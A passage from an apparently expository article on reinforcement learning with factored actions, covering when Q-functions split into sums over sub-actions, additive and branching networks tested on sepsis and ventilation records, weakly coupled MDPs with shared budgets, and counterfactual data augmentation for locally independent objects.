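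Another of their examples violates only the reward condition, with γ = 1. From (0,0), the rewards are 7 for down-left, 2 for up-left, 3 for down-right and 1.5 for up-right. These rewards can't be written as a vertical term plus a horizontal term, because down-left and up-right total 8.5 while up-left and down-right total 5. But the states that the first three moves lead to have values of 1.5, 1 and 4 under the policy, which makes the Q-values 8.5, 3, 7 and 1.5. Both pairs of Q-values total 10, so the Q-values can be written as such a sum.

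These examples use numbers chosen to make the errors cancel. A slightly different reward or discount factor would make the sum wrong, so the examples give no practical reason to trust it when the conditions fail.

### Only each part's own probabilities matter

Every assumption appears in a key step of the proof, and Tang and colleagues conjecture from this that the conditions can't be relaxed in general. But the proof uses less than the conditions provide. The following relaxation is a derivation made here and does not appear in their paper. Keep the reward condition, and replace the other two with conditions on one part at a time:

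P( φ_d(s′) = z_d′ | s, a ) = p_d(z_d′ | z_d, a_d)

π(a_d | s) = π_d(a_d | z_d)

The first condition is that the next value of z_d depends only on its current value and its own sub-action, a_d. The second is that the probability of choosing a_d depends only on z_d. Both concern marginal probabilities, meaning those for one part regardless of what the others do, and neither requires the parts to be independent of one another.

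The induction still works. Suppose Q^(h)(s, a) = Σ_d q_d(z_d, a_d). Averaging over actions gives a sum of terms v_d(z_d), since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average of q_d needs only the probabilities of a_d. Averaging over next states gives

E[ Σ_d v_d(z_d′) | s, a ] = Σ_d Σ_{z_d′} p_d(z_d′ | z_d, a_d) v_d(z_d′)

for the same reason. Adding the rewards completes the step. The argument for the best policy goes through as well, because it also averages only sums. If the conjecture means that no weaker conditions of this kind would do, it is false.

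Correlated noise therefore doesn't change the total value when rewards add. Take two working machines that each fail with probability 0.05 per step, stay down once they fail, and earn a reward of 1 per step while they work. Both survive a step with probability 0.9025 if they fail independently, and 0.95 if they fail only in power cuts that hit both. The product condition fails in the second case, but at γ = 0.9 each machine has value 6.9 in both cases, and the pair has value 13.8.

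The result depends on the total reward being the sum of the machines' rewards. If the pair instead earns 1 per step as long as at least one machine works, it is worth 8.5 with independent failures and 6.9 with shared power cuts. The result also covers only expected reward. Shared power cuts make the total more variable, which would matter to an operator who wanted to avoid bad outcomes.

The marginals themselves must not depend on the other parts. The robot that sometimes loses its mail when it spills its coffee violates this condition. It can spill coffee only if it has some, so its chance of keeping the mail depends on whether it has coffee.

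The relaxed conditions also let the parts share a variable. Suppose four disconnected machines fail more often in storms, and the weather changes at random from step to step. Each machine's abstract state must then include the weather. The original transition condition fails because multiplying the four machines' transition probabilities treats the next step's weather as four separate draws, which could disagree. The marginal conditions hold, so one can solve four problems with four states and two actions each instead of a joint problem with 32 states and 16 joint actions.

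This gives a test for factored MDPs whose reward is a sum of terms. For each term, the test collects the variables the term depends on, their parents, and so on, then lists the sub-actions that influence any of these variables. If no sub-action appears on more than one list, the problem splits into independent parts, even if the sets of variables overlap. The ring of machines with four switches fails because each machine's reward depends on every machine in the ring, and therefore on every switch. A one-way chain with a switch for each machine also fails if machines 5 and 10 both produce rewards, since switches 1 to 5 affect both rewards.

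The policy can also make the sub-actions depend on each other. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (Chen and Peng, 2025) gives an example in which a coin flip at each step decides which of two agents acts and which stays idle. The two choices are completely dependent, but each agent acts half the time whatever state the other is in. If an administrator flips a coin to choose which of the two earlier machines to reboot, each machine is worth 8.2 when both are down, and the pair is worth exactly twice that. Choosing a machine that is down instead raises the pair's value to 17.1, but each machine's chance of a reboot then depends on the other's status, so the marginal condition fails.

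### When the sum has to work for every reward

The marginal conditions are also necessary, in a certain sense. Chen and Peng study states that are explicitly made of parts, with rewards of the form r_A(s_A, a_A) + r_B(s_B, a_B). They call the matrix of transition probabilities between state-action pairs under the policy separable if it is a weighted sum of matrices for independent agents, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. Full separability is the special case with only one such matrix. They prove that the Q-function splits for every choice of the two rewards exactly when the matrix is separable. Requiring the split for every choice excludes the examples in which a particular reward cancels an error.

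Separability is equivalent to the marginal conditions. If the matrix is separable, summing over agent B's next state and action removes B from every matrix in the weighted sum, which leaves probabilities for A that depend only on A's own state and action. Conversely, if the marginal conditions hold, the Q-function splits for every reward, so the matrix is separable by Chen and Peng's theorem.

Their proof of necessity uses some heavy linear algebra, but a shorter argument reaches the marginal conditions directly. Set B's reward to zero and let A's reward be any function of A's own state and action. If the Q-function splits, it is then a function Q_A of A's own state and action only, and the look-ahead equation is

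Q_A(s_A, a_A) = r_A(s_A, a_A) + γ E[ Q_A(s_A′, a_A′) | s, a ]

Since Q_A and r_A don't depend on B, the expected next value of Q_A doesn't either. The map from r_A to Q_A is linear and one-to-one, so every function of A's state and action is the Q_A of some reward. If Q_A equals 1 for one state-action pair and 0 for all others, its expected next value is the probability that A's next state and action will be that pair, so this probability doesn't depend on B. The same holds for every pair, and for B with the roles reversed.

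The marginal conditions are also easier to check than the value function. At each state along a trajectory, Chen and Peng compare an agent's next-step probabilities with the closest ones that depend only on that agent's own state and action, without computing long-run values. In simulations with 1,800 agents, each with four states, a trajectory of 9,000 steps gave a useful estimate, although the joint problem has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states.

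Tang and colleagues' sum needs even less, because each term q_d(s, a_d) may depend on the entire state. Put the cables back between the four machines, give each operator a switch, and suppose that at each step only one switch, chosen at random, takes effect. The next-state distribution is then the average of four distributions, each of which depends on one switch. For any policy π, the expected value of the next state is therefore a sum of four terms:

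Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) = Σ_d ¼ Σ_{s′} P^(d)(s′ | s, a_d) V^π(s′)

Here P^(d) is the distribution when switch d is live. The Q-function splits by switch, so each operator can choose the best setting independently, even though no machine can be separated from the rest. But each term contains V^π, the value function of the whole ring, so computing the terms still requires solving the 16-state problem. Splitting the problem itself, and not just the choice of action, also requires each term to depend only on its own part of the state.

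### An exact test that requires the answer

Tang and colleagues also derive a condition that must hold whenever their sum is exact. Write the Q-values of all state-action pairs as a vector Q, the rewards as a vector R, and the probabilities of moving between pairs under the policy as a matrix P^π. The Bellman equation Q = R + γP^πQ then has the solution

Q = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ R

The Q-function can be written as a table with one row per joint action and one column per state. The matrix Ψ has one row per joint action and one column per sub-action option, with a 1 where the joint action includes that option and a 0 elsewhere. The Q-function is a sum over sub-actions only if the table equals ΨW for some matrix W, whose entries are the values of each option in each state.

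The condition is also sufficient, because it is the definition of a sum written in matrix form. With two yes-or-no sub-actions, it reduces to the test with two totals, which is one equation per state. With ten yes-or-no drugs, each state has 1,024 joint actions and 11 free parameters, which leaves 1,013 equations to check.

The paper acknowledges that the condition is probably impossible to verify in most settings. The inverse mixes all the transition probabilities and rewards together, so the condition can't be split into separate requirements on each, like those in the paper's theorem. For the ring of four machines with four switches, the matrix to invert has 256 rows. For thirty machines with thirty switches, it has about 10¹⁸. Even for a small problem, the test requires the exact transition probabilities and rewards, and anyone who has those can compute the Q-function without assuming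 that it splits.

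## What does it cost to treat interacting actions as independent?

Treating interacting actions as independent introduces an error into the Q-function that more data can't remove. It also leaves the learner with fewer parameters to estimate, which reduces random error when data is scarce. This simplification is usually worthwhile when sub-actions reinforce one another or barely interact, but it can fail badly when two sub-actions that help separately do harm together.

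### Fewer numbers to estimate

For three drugs that can each be given or withheld, an unstructured network needs eight outputs per state, one per combination. The additive network that Tang and colleagues propose has six outputs, two per drug, and values a combination by adding up three of them, one for each drug. The six outputs have only four degrees of freedom, because adding 1 to both outputs for one drug and subtracting 1 from both outputs for another leaves every total unchanged. Those four are the value of giving no drugs and the extra value of each drug.

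Suppose a learner observes every combination of drugs n times in the same state, and each observation carries random noise with variance σ². If the learner estimates every combination separately, each estimate has variance σ²/n. If it uses least squares to fit a sum of a baseline and one effect per drug, the average variance is σ²/n multiplied by the number of free values and divided by the number of combinations. This reduces the variance to three quarters of σ²/n with two drugs, half with three, and about 1% with ten, because 11 free values replace 1,024.

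Tang and colleagues make the same point with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. They show that the additive class has a smaller lower bound on its complexity. This alone does not prove that the complexity itself is smaller, but the conclusion holds because the unstructured learner can represent every additive function and many others.

### Two drugs that interact

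Tang and colleagues work out the error for a one-step decision. Suppose there are two drugs, and giving neither is worth 0, giving either one alone is worth 1, and giving both is worth 2 + b, where b is the interaction term.

A sum fits exactly only if "neither" and "both" have the same total as "only A" and "only B", and here the totals differ by b. If the learner has seen all four combinations equally often, the best additive fit spreads this difference evenly, lowering "neither" and "both" by b/4 and raising the other two by b/4. The fitted values are then −b/4 for "neither", 1 + b/4 for "only A" and for "only B", and 2 + 3b/4 for "both".

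| b | Neither: true (fitted) | One drug: true (fitted) | Both: true (fitted) | Highest fitted value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (−0.25) | 1 (1.25) | 3 (2.75) | both | 0 |
| −1 | 0 (0.25) | 1 (0.75) | 1 (1.25) | both | 0 |
| −1.5 | 0 (0.375) | 1 (0.625) | 0.5 (0.875) | both | 0.5 |
| −3 | 0 (0.75) | 1 (0.25) | −1 (−0.25) | neither | 1 |

The fit assigns each drug its average effect. A drug adds 1 when given alone and 1 + b when given on top of the other, so the average is 1 + b/2. The agent therefore gives both drugs when b is above −2 and neither when b is below −2. It never gives exactly one, although that is the best choice whenever b is below −1. When b is −1 or higher, the agent chooses correctly, even though the fitted values are wrong unless b is 0. The two robots that can each put out a fire are the borderline case, b = −1.

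A larger interaction can cause a smaller loss. Suppose drug A alone is still worth 1 and drug B alone is worth 0.2. If the interaction b is −0.3, both together are worth 0.9 and B's average effect is 0.05, so the agent gives both drugs and loses 0.1 compared with giving A alone. If b is −1, both together are worth 0.2 and B's average effect is −0.3, so the agent correctly gives A alone. Tang and colleagues find that the choice is always right when each drug helps on its own and b is not negative.

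They argue that medicine often fits this description, because doctors tend to combine drugs that work through different mechanisms. In sepsis, fluids return more blood to the heart, while vasopressors stimulate the heart muscle and increase the resistance of the blood vessels. Some evidence suggests that the two together correct low blood pressure better than either alone. They advise against the method for two drugs that each raise blood pressure but lower it when given together.

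With enough data, an unstructured learner becomes more accurate than an additive one. With two drugs and n observations of each combination, the additive fit has a mean squared error of 3σ²/(4n) + b²/16, compared with σ²/n for separate estimates. The additive fit is therefore more accurate until n reaches 4σ²/b². If the noise variance σ² is 1, that is 16 observations of each combination when b is 0.5, and 400 when b is 0.1.

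This calculation assumes evenly distributed data, and gaps in the data can do much more harm. If no patient in the records ever received both drugs, the additive fit matches the other three values exactly and predicts 2 for the combination, whatever b is. At b = −3, the agent gives both drugs and gets −1, the worst outcome available. More records would not change the prediction unless some of them included the combination. Tang and colleagues warn of this danger and recommend combining the additive network with a method that keeps the agent away from rarely observed actions.

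### Errors over several steps

An additive fit that ranks the current actions correctly can still mislead the agent about earlier ones. When b = 2, both drugs together are worth 4, but the fit values them at 3.5. Suppose that one step earlier, the agent can either move to this state or end the episode with a reward of 3.3. At γ = 0.9, moving on is worth 3.6, but the learner estimates 3.15 and ends the episode. Tang and colleagues suggest that induction can extend their one-step analysis to longer problems, but this example shows that the guarantee for b ≥ −1 doesn't carry over to a second step.

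For longer problems they also bound the loss when the learner plans in a nearby problem where the linear Q-decomposition is exact, instead of in the true problem. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is the same as for approximate merging, 2ε_r/(1 − γ) + γε_p/(1 − γ)², but ε_r and ε_p now measure how far the nearby problem's rewards and transitions are from the true ones. With γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.02 and ε_p = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, when values can reach 10. With the same errors at γ = 0.99, the bound is 103, which is uninformative because values can't exceed 100.

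Tang and colleagues call the bound loose, which is true over long horizons, but it can be exact for a single step. The closest additive rewards for the two drugs differ from the true rewards by |b|/4, so the bound is |b|/2. When b is just below −2, the bound is about 1, which is what the agent loses. The bound applies to planning in an approximate model, whereas their experiments train an additive Q-network directly.

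### The sepsis experiments

In 2022, Tang and colleagues tested the additive network on a simulator of patients with sepsis. The state includes the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and whether the patient has diabetes. The doctor can give or withhold each of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, which makes 8 joint actions. A patient goes home alive, for a reward of 1, once all vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped. A patient with three or more abnormal vital signs dies, for a reward of −1.

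The simulator does not meet the conditions for an exact sum, because antibiotics and vasopressors both affect blood pressure and survival depends on several vital signs at once. The researchers generated data sets of different sizes, trained an additive network and an unstructured one on each with the same algorithm, and repeated every setting ten times. The best possible policy scores 0.736.

When the recorded doctor chose treatments at random, the additive network did consistently better with fewer than about 5,000 episodes. The gap closed with more data, and the unstructured network eventually did better, as expected from the break-even calculation. The additive network's advantage on small data sets was larger when the recorded doctor chose the best treatment less often than chance. When the doctor never chose it, the unstructured network did poorly even on large data sets because it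 had no data on that treatment, whereas the additive network could estimate its value from other combinations. The same extrapolation does harm when b is strongly negative.

For each run, the researchers kept the training iteration that performed best in the simulator. That removes one source of noise from the comparison, but nobody can do it with real patients.

They also used records of 19,287 intensive-care patients from the public MIMIC-III database. Every four hours, the agent chooses one of five doses of fluid and one of five doses of vasopressor, which makes 25 joint actions. The additive network has 9 free values per state. The reward is 100 if the patient survives for 48 hours and 0 otherwise. They trained both networks with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which only considers actions that clinicians in the records take often enough in similar states.

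The researchers could not try the learned policies on patients, so they estimated the policies' value from the test records. They used weighted importance sampling, which averages patients' outcomes and gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. The additive policy scored 91.62 and the clinicians scored 90.29, a difference smaller than the policy's standard error of 2.12.

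The estimate also depends on few patients. The test set had about 2,900, but the effective sample size for the additive policy was 178. A patient's weight is a product over all decisions, so one strong disagreement can remove the patient from the average. The policy agreed with the clinicians on 62% of decisions. If agreements were independent, only about one patient in 5,000 would match on all 18 decisions in 72 hours. The weights also depend on the probability that a clinician would choose each dose, which the researchers estimated from similar patients.

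The recommended doses are more informative. The unstructured policy almost never recommended more than 500 mL of fluid, while the additive policy and the clinicians did so more often. Guidelines call for large volumes in critically ill patients. The researchers found that patients who received high doses varied more, and they suspect that this variety and the smaller number of cases kept the unstructured network from learning what those doses do. The additive network could apply what it learned about fluids from one vasopressor dose to the others. The additive policy is closer to clinical practice, but this is not evidence that more patients would survive.

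### Networks that choose sub-actions separately

The additive network is one of several designs that avoid having an output for every joint action. Most of them start from a branching network, where a shared part processes the state and each sub-action has its own output head to score its options. In the simplest version, each head learns from the total reward and treats the other heads' choices as noise. Other versions combine the heads into one Q-function.

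An agent can choose quickly if it only has to pick the best option in each head. With ten yes-or-no drugs, it compares 20 numbers instead of 1,024. For this to work, the separately best sub-actions must together have the highest joint Q-value, a requirement called Individual-Global-Max (IGM). Adding the separate values always meets this requirement, an approach that goes back to value decomposition networks (VDN). Monotonic mixing, used in the multi-agent methods QMIX and QPLEX, also meets it by combining the values with a function that never falls when one of them rises.

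IGM is a property of the learned Q-function, and a network can satisfy it but still select a bad action, as the additive fit does at b = −3. Monotonic mixing does not fix this case. It can represent the two-drug values exactly if b is at least −1, because then neither drug does harm. Below −1, drug B helps a patient who has not had drug A but harms one who has, and no monotonic mixer can represent this reversal.

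So in the two-drug problem, monotonic mixing corrects the values only where the additive fit already makes the right choice. This also holds for any number of sub-actions and options in a single step, provided the data covers all combinations evenly. If one option is better than another whatever the other sub-actions are, it is also better on average, and the additive fit estimates that average. More accurate values can still improve earlier decisions, and uneven data can distort the additive fit.

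An autoregressive design chooses the sub-actions in order, and each head receives the choices already made. At b = −3, it can give drug A and then withhold drug B because the patient has had A. It can represent any interaction, but the heads must run one after another, usually in an order fixed in advance. *BraVE* (2024) arranges the sub-actions in a tree, which also relies on a fixed order, and notes that forbidden combinations could be removed from such a tree.

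Tang and colleagues also suggest keeping the sum and adding a term for the interaction. Restricting this term to pairs or triples of sub-actions and penalising large values can preserve most of the saving. In their formulation, the term depends on the joint action but not on the state, so it can represent a clash between two drugs, but not one that occurs only in patients with kidney failure. If the term also depends on the state, ten drugs need 45 pair terms per state in addition to the 11 free values, still far fewer than 1,024.

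| Design | Outputs for ten yes-or-no drugs | Values of b it can represent exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Additive mixing | 20 | only 0 |
| Monotonic mixing | 20, plus a mixing network | −1 and above |
| Sum with pair terms | 20 + 45 | all |
| Autoregressive | 20, in ten successive steps | all |
| One output per joint action | 1,024 | all |

### Learning one sub-action at a time

For separable effects, where each sub-action sets its own state variables, Lee and colleagues improve one sub-action's policy at a time. This method fails in different cases from the additive fit. At b = −3, it finds the best choice from any starting point, because it adds a drug only if that helps given the current treatment. Suppose instead that either drug alone is worth −1 and both together are worth 3. Starting from no treatment, adding either drug lowers the value, so the method stays at no treatment, which is worth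 0. The additive fit gives each drug an average effect of 1.5 and correctly chooses both.

Separable effects also reduce the data needed to learn a model. An unstructured model requires a number of samples proportional to |S|²|A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of joint actions. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, sub-actions set some state variables directly, and the joint action affects the remaining variables only through these. This divides the number of samples needed for the remaining variables by |A|, ignoring logarithmic factors. Learning the effects of each sub-action then takes a separate, smaller number of samples.

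The practical version, action-decomposed Q-learning, trains one network per sub-action and combines them with a mixing network. For each sub-action, it learns a model of what happens when only that sub-action is taken. It then rewrites recorded transitions to match this model and trains the sub-action's network on the result.

The researchers tested it on a simulated point that two forces push around a plane, with each force divided into 9 to 33 bins. Most versions learned faster than a baseline that averages the two networks, and methods with one output per joint action failed to learn. The best version used a linear mixer and stopped using the learned model once the agent was doing well. This is a favourable test because the two forces act on separate coordinates.

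They also tried the method on sepsis treatment in MIMIC-III, with 25 to 196 joint actions. At a given effective sample size, its policies generally had higher estimated values than those from unstructured BCQ or the additive version by Tang and colleagues. However, they evaluated the policies in the same way, so the result has the same weaknesses.

The method also assumes that the state variables are known and that each sub-action affects different ones. The sepsis experiment used 64 numbers that a neural network extracted from the patient's history, and nothing ensures that fluids and vasopressors change different ones. The paper reports a cohort of 177,877 patients, nine times as many as Tang and colleagues found in the same database, so the figure probably counts something other than patients.

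### Ruling out untried combinations

*IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an additive network to recommend ventilator settings, with records from 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation. The six settings include air pressure and the amount of oxygen, and clinicians divided the continuous ones into bins. There are 26,880 possible combinations, but an additive network needs fewer than 40 outputs to represent them.

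They also limited the agent to the 1,870 combinations that occur in the records, reasoning that clinicians avoid dangerous ones. This rule prevents the error from the two-drug example, where a learner with no data on the combination assumes that the effects add. But it also stops the agent from recommending a good combination that nobody has tried, which the additive network could do in the sepsis simulator. The agent can no longer pick each setting separately, because the separately best settings may form a combination that isn't in the records. It has to compute 1,870 sums instead, which is still easy.

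They measured each policy's estimated value and how closely its choices resembled the recorded ones:

| Policy | Estimated value | Similarity to the records (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | |
| Hybrid IQL, with continuous settings | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| Additive network | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| Hybrid EDAC, with continuous settings | −3.02 | −38.13 |

The learned policies with higher estimated values differ more from the records. Yousuf and colleagues warn that their evaluation method can overestimate the value of such policies, so some of the apparent improvement may not be real. They also did not test a network with one output for each of the 1,870 combinations. The study therefore shows that an additive network is workable at this scale, but not whether the additive assumption helped or hurt.

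Dividing continuous settings into bins also lowered the Hybrid IQL policy's similarity score. The score fell from −0.38 to −35.99 when the most common value in each bin was used, and to about −2,453 when values were picked uniformly within each bin.

### Comparing the designs

Flavin and Sen compared the designs in 220 configurations, running each one five times. They tested three families of learning algorithm with discrete, continuous and mixed actions in several small simulated tasks. DQN learns a Q-function. PPO adjusts a policy directly and uses a value estimate to judge its actions. SAC learns both a Q-function and a policy, and also rewards randomness in the policy.

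One of their tasks isolates the benefit of the additive design. It has two sub-actions with five options each, and the state indicates which sub-action matters and what its target is. The reward is 1 for hitting the target, −1 for missing it, and −0.1 for using the other sub-action. Ordinary PPO evaluates both sub-actions by the total reward, so the large swings from one obscure the small penalty for the other. After 100,000 steps it scored 6.7, whereas PPO with an additive value estimate scored 82.3. In any given state, the reward is exactly a sum over the two sub-actions, and the next state is random. The additive estimate therefore introduces no bias, and the whole gain comes from less noise.

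Across the other tasks, PPO worked best with a value estimate split by sub-action. For DQN and SAC, autoregressive choice was the most dependable design, although it slowed the agent down. Monotonic mixing did not improve on a plain branching network in simple single-agent tasks, and with DQN it got worse as the number of options grew. Flavin and Sen recommend the additive branching network as the default, and autoregressive choice when there is enough compute for it.

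Networks with one output per joint action generally did worse, although they often ran faster because a graphics processor can compute all the outputs at once. Most of the joint action spaces had between 300 and 6,000 combinations, so the comparison doesn't show how the designs would rank in much larger spaces.

*Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Landers, Killian et al., 2026) compares four kinds of policy under the same training objective, using recorded data from simulated robots with 6 to 38 separately controlled dimensions. One chooses all sub-actions independently, and another chooses them autoregressively, so each choice depends on the earlier ones. A third, *SAINT* (2025), uses attention to share information among the sub-actions before each output head chooses. The paper's own method, SPIN, uses the same network as SAINT but trains it in two stages.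 It first trains the network to fill in hidden parts of recorded joint actions, then freezes it and trains only small output heads for control.

| Source of the recorded data | Independent | Autoregressive | SAINT | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | 341.8 | 334.7 | 343.0 | 345.2 |
| Fully trained policy | 778.1 | 770.3 | 773.1 | 778.7 |
| Both | 724.7 | 717.2 | 733.3 | 753.2 |
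| Both, plus random actions | 388.3 | 395.6 | 438.9 | 499.2 |

The table gives average returns over four tasks. When a single policy generated the data, the independent policy did about as well as any other. On the most mixed data, SPIN did 29% better than the independent policy.

SPIN's advantage over the independent policy on mixed data more likely comes from a representation that makes good actions easier to learn than from an ability to express correlated choices. Suppose half the doctors in a data set give only drug A and the other half give only drug B. A policy that draws the two choices independently gives both drugs to a quarter of its patients and neither to another quarter. *SAINT* and SPIN can't copy this mixture either, because their heads also make independent draws once the state is fixed. *SAINT* describes its output as losing no modelling capacity, which is true for a policy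 that always takes the same action in a given state, but not for this mixture. The autoregressive policy can copy the mixture, yet it scored only slightly higher than the independent policy on the most mixed data.

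## In which worlds does the split fail, and what can be kept?

A split fails when the parts share a budget, touch one another, earn a joint reward or respond to a hidden common cause. It can also seem to hold only because the agent's usual behavior masks the effect of a variable that matters. In most of these cases, something can still be kept, such as a separate model for each part or independence in the many states where nothing interacts.

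### A shared budget

Take again the two disconnected machines that stay down until someone repairs them, then work forever and earn 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, their joint value depends on the repair budget:

| Machines working now | One repair per step | Two repairs per step |
|---|---|---|
| both | 20 | 20 |
| only the first | 19 | 19 |
| only the second | 19 | 19 |
| neither | 17.1 | 18 |

With two repairs, the first and last rows add up to 38, the same as the two middle rows, so a sum fits. With one repair, the first and last rows add up to only 37.1, so a sum doesn't fit. The transitions and rewards still split, and only the choice of repairs links the machines.

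El Shar and Jiang (2023), in *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks*, study the general form of this problem, the weakly coupled MDP. It consists of subproblems with independent transitions and rewards that add up. The subproblems may share an outside variable that no action affects, such as the price of electricity. The only other link is one or more limits on the total resources that the sub-actions use in a step. "Weakly" describes the form of the link, and the limit itself can matter a great deal. (In the survey of reinforcement learning for economics, "weak coupling" meant something else, namely small dependencies between variables.)

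The standard way to split such a problem is to replace the limit with a price, a method called Lagrangian relaxation. Each operator may use as many repairs as it likes but pays λ for each one, and the system receives a credit of λ for every repair in the budget. With a fixed budget of b repairs per step, the value of the relaxed problem is

V^λ(s) = λb / (1 − γ) + Σᵢ Vᵢ^λ(sᵢ)

where Vᵢ^λ is the value of machine i alone when repairs cost λ. This is never below the true optimal value. A policy that respects the budget is still allowed and receives at least as much credit as it pays, and the relaxed problem also allows other policies. One solves the small problems at several prices and keeps the lowest total.

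How tight this bound is depends on how long the shortage lasts. Suppose two machines share one service per step, and each works at the next step only if it is serviced now. Without a price, their separate values add up to 18, but the true value is 9. At a price of 0.9, a service costs exactly what it earns, so each machine is worth 0 and the bound is just the credit, 0.9 × 10 = 9, which equals the true value.

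A constant price doesn't help with the two broken machines. For any price λ up to 9, the bound is 10λ + 2(9 − λ) = 18 + 8λ, which is lowest when repairs are free. Repairs are scarce only at the first step, but a constant price also credits the system for unused repairs at every later step. A price of 0.9 at the first step and zero afterwards gives the right answer. Each operator then gets 8.1 whether it repairs now or waits, so the bound is 0.9 + 8.1 + 8.1 = 17.1.

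Prices can also determine which processes get the resource. In a restless bandit, each process is either active or passive, and one budget limits how many can be active. Whittle's rule finds the price at which each process is just worth activating, then activates the processes with the highest prices. El Shar and Jiang warn that the conditions under which this rule is close to optimal are hard to verify.

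Large numbers of processes make the problem easier, because random swings in their demand for the resource largely cancel out. *Asymptotically Optimal Policies for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies many identical processes with several actions each, and gives policies that approach the optimum as the number of processes grows. *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) reduces the optimality gap to order 1/N for N processes, and *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) extends earlier convergence results to processes that share several limits.

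El Shar and Jiang use the relaxed values as upper bounds on an ordinary learner's Q-value estimates, and their algorithm lowers any estimate that exceeds its bound. As in the ring, a few joint observations cover all the small problems. With three subproblems of three states and two actions each, six well-chosen joint state-action pairs out of 216 are enough. The tabular version converges to the optimal Q-function, but it must still visit every joint pair repeatedly. They tested the approach on charging electric cars, controlling stock for ten products and assigning adverts to six advertisers, and it earned the highest reward in all three. On the charging problem, a method that acts directly on the relaxed values had nearly caught up by the end of training.

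### Contact between objects

A taxi's next position depends only on its own position and the driver's action, but its passenger's next position depends on the taxi's whenever the passenger is on board. Boarding also requires the taxi to be in the right place. The passenger's part therefore breaks the transition condition.

Suppose the street is ten moves long, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent earns 1 for picking the passenger up, which ends the episode. The state is worth 1 if the taxi and passenger are at the same end, and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, if they are at opposite ends. The value of the taxi's position therefore depends on where the passenger is, which a sum of a taxi term and a passenger term can't represent. Any such sum gives the two same-end states the same total as the two opposite-end states, but the true totals are 2 and about 0.70, so the sum is off by at least 0.32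 in one of the four states.

The agent can still model the taxi and the passenger separately. It learns how the taxi moves from every trip, with or without a passenger. The passenger's model needs only a few rules, since a waiting passenger stays put and a passenger on board moves with the taxi.

Contacts also make learning harder because they are rare. A robot that has to move objects spends most of its early training away from them, so it seldom sees a state in which its actions affect them. *CAIMAN* (2025) adds a bonus for reaching states where the robot can influence an object.

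A learner can estimate what a different action would have done by measuring how far the actual outcome was from its prediction, then adding that difference to its prediction for the other action. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) notes that this can fail when objects are in contact. For example, if a gust pushes a block into a wall it already touches, the block doesn't move. The record then contains no trace of the gust, even though it would have affected the block if the robot had pulled the block into the open.

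### Independence that holds only in some states

In most states the taxi and the passenger don't interact. A factored MDP can't express this with parent sets alone, because its graph must include an arrow from one variable to another if the first ever influences the second. Any billiard ball can hit any other, so their graph has every possible arrow, even though at most moments each ball rolls on its own.

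Context-specific independence covers this case for variables with a few discrete values. One variable is independent of another in a context if the second has no effect on the first when certain other variables have particular values. Guestrin and colleagues give the example of a factory cell that anodizes parts and may receive them from any other cell. When the order is for a cylindrical part, only the cells with a lathe matter. If two of ten cells have a lathe and each cell is either working well or not, there are four cases to consider during that order instead of 1,024.

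*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) extends the idea to regions of a continuous state space. Two parts are locally independent in a region of states and actions if no arrow connects them there. For instance, a robot's two arms are locally independent whenever they are too far apart to touch.

Their method, CoDA, uses this to make new training data out of old. It takes two recorded transitions, finds the parts that are independent in both, and swaps one of them. It then checks that the parts would also be independent in the new combination, and discards the combination if not. Suppose two balls roll along the same line:

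| | Red ball | Blue ball | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded transition 1 | 2 → 3 | 8 → 7 | |
| Recorded transition 2 | 6 → 7 | 12 → 11 | |
| Red from 1, blue from 2 | 2 → 3 | 12 → 11 | kept |
| Red from 2, blue from 1 | 6 → 7 | 8 → 7 | discarded, since the balls would collide |

With n transitions and m independent parts, there are up to nᵐ combinations, so a thousand transitions of three balls give up to a billion. These add no information about how a single ball rolls, but they help a learner of Q-values, which needs data on many joint positions. The long-run value depends on all the balls, even when they don't affect each other in the next step. The learner also needs a reward function to label the new transitions.

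A swap between two regions is justified only if the parts are locally independent in each region and each part follows the same rule in both. Pitis and colleagues imagine two rooms, one with an icy floor. The floor never changes within a room, so it seems irrelevant to movement, but a slide recorded on the ice is false data in the dry room.

They tested CoDA on a version of Pong with three parts, the ball and two paddles. The agent learned from a fixed set of recorded transitions, and CoDA had to learn for itself when the parts were independent. The table gives the success rate in percent:

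| Recorded transitions | Recorded data only | Plus data from a learned model | Plus an equal amount of CoDA data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 |

Adding CoDA data helped about as much as doubling the recorded data, and more for the smallest dataset. In a task with bouncing objects, CoDA did better with the true independence pattern than with a learned one. In two robot tasks, CoDA roughly doubled learning speed using a rule of thumb that treats objects more than 10 cm apart as independent.

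CoDA discards every combination in which parts interact, so the augmented data under-represents contact, and the agent still has to learn about collisions from real experience. Adding five artificial samples for each real one worked slightly worse than adding three, which Pitis and colleagues attribute to this kind of shift in the data.

CoDA also needs parts that are completely disconnected. If one arm is pushing two blocks at once, both blocks depend on the arm, so CoDA can't swap either block alone. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) handles this case by learning a model in which each variable has its own local parents. It generates new combinations of states and actions and uses the model to predict what happens next. An agent trained this way solved a robot task outside its recorded data, where standard offline RL methods failed.

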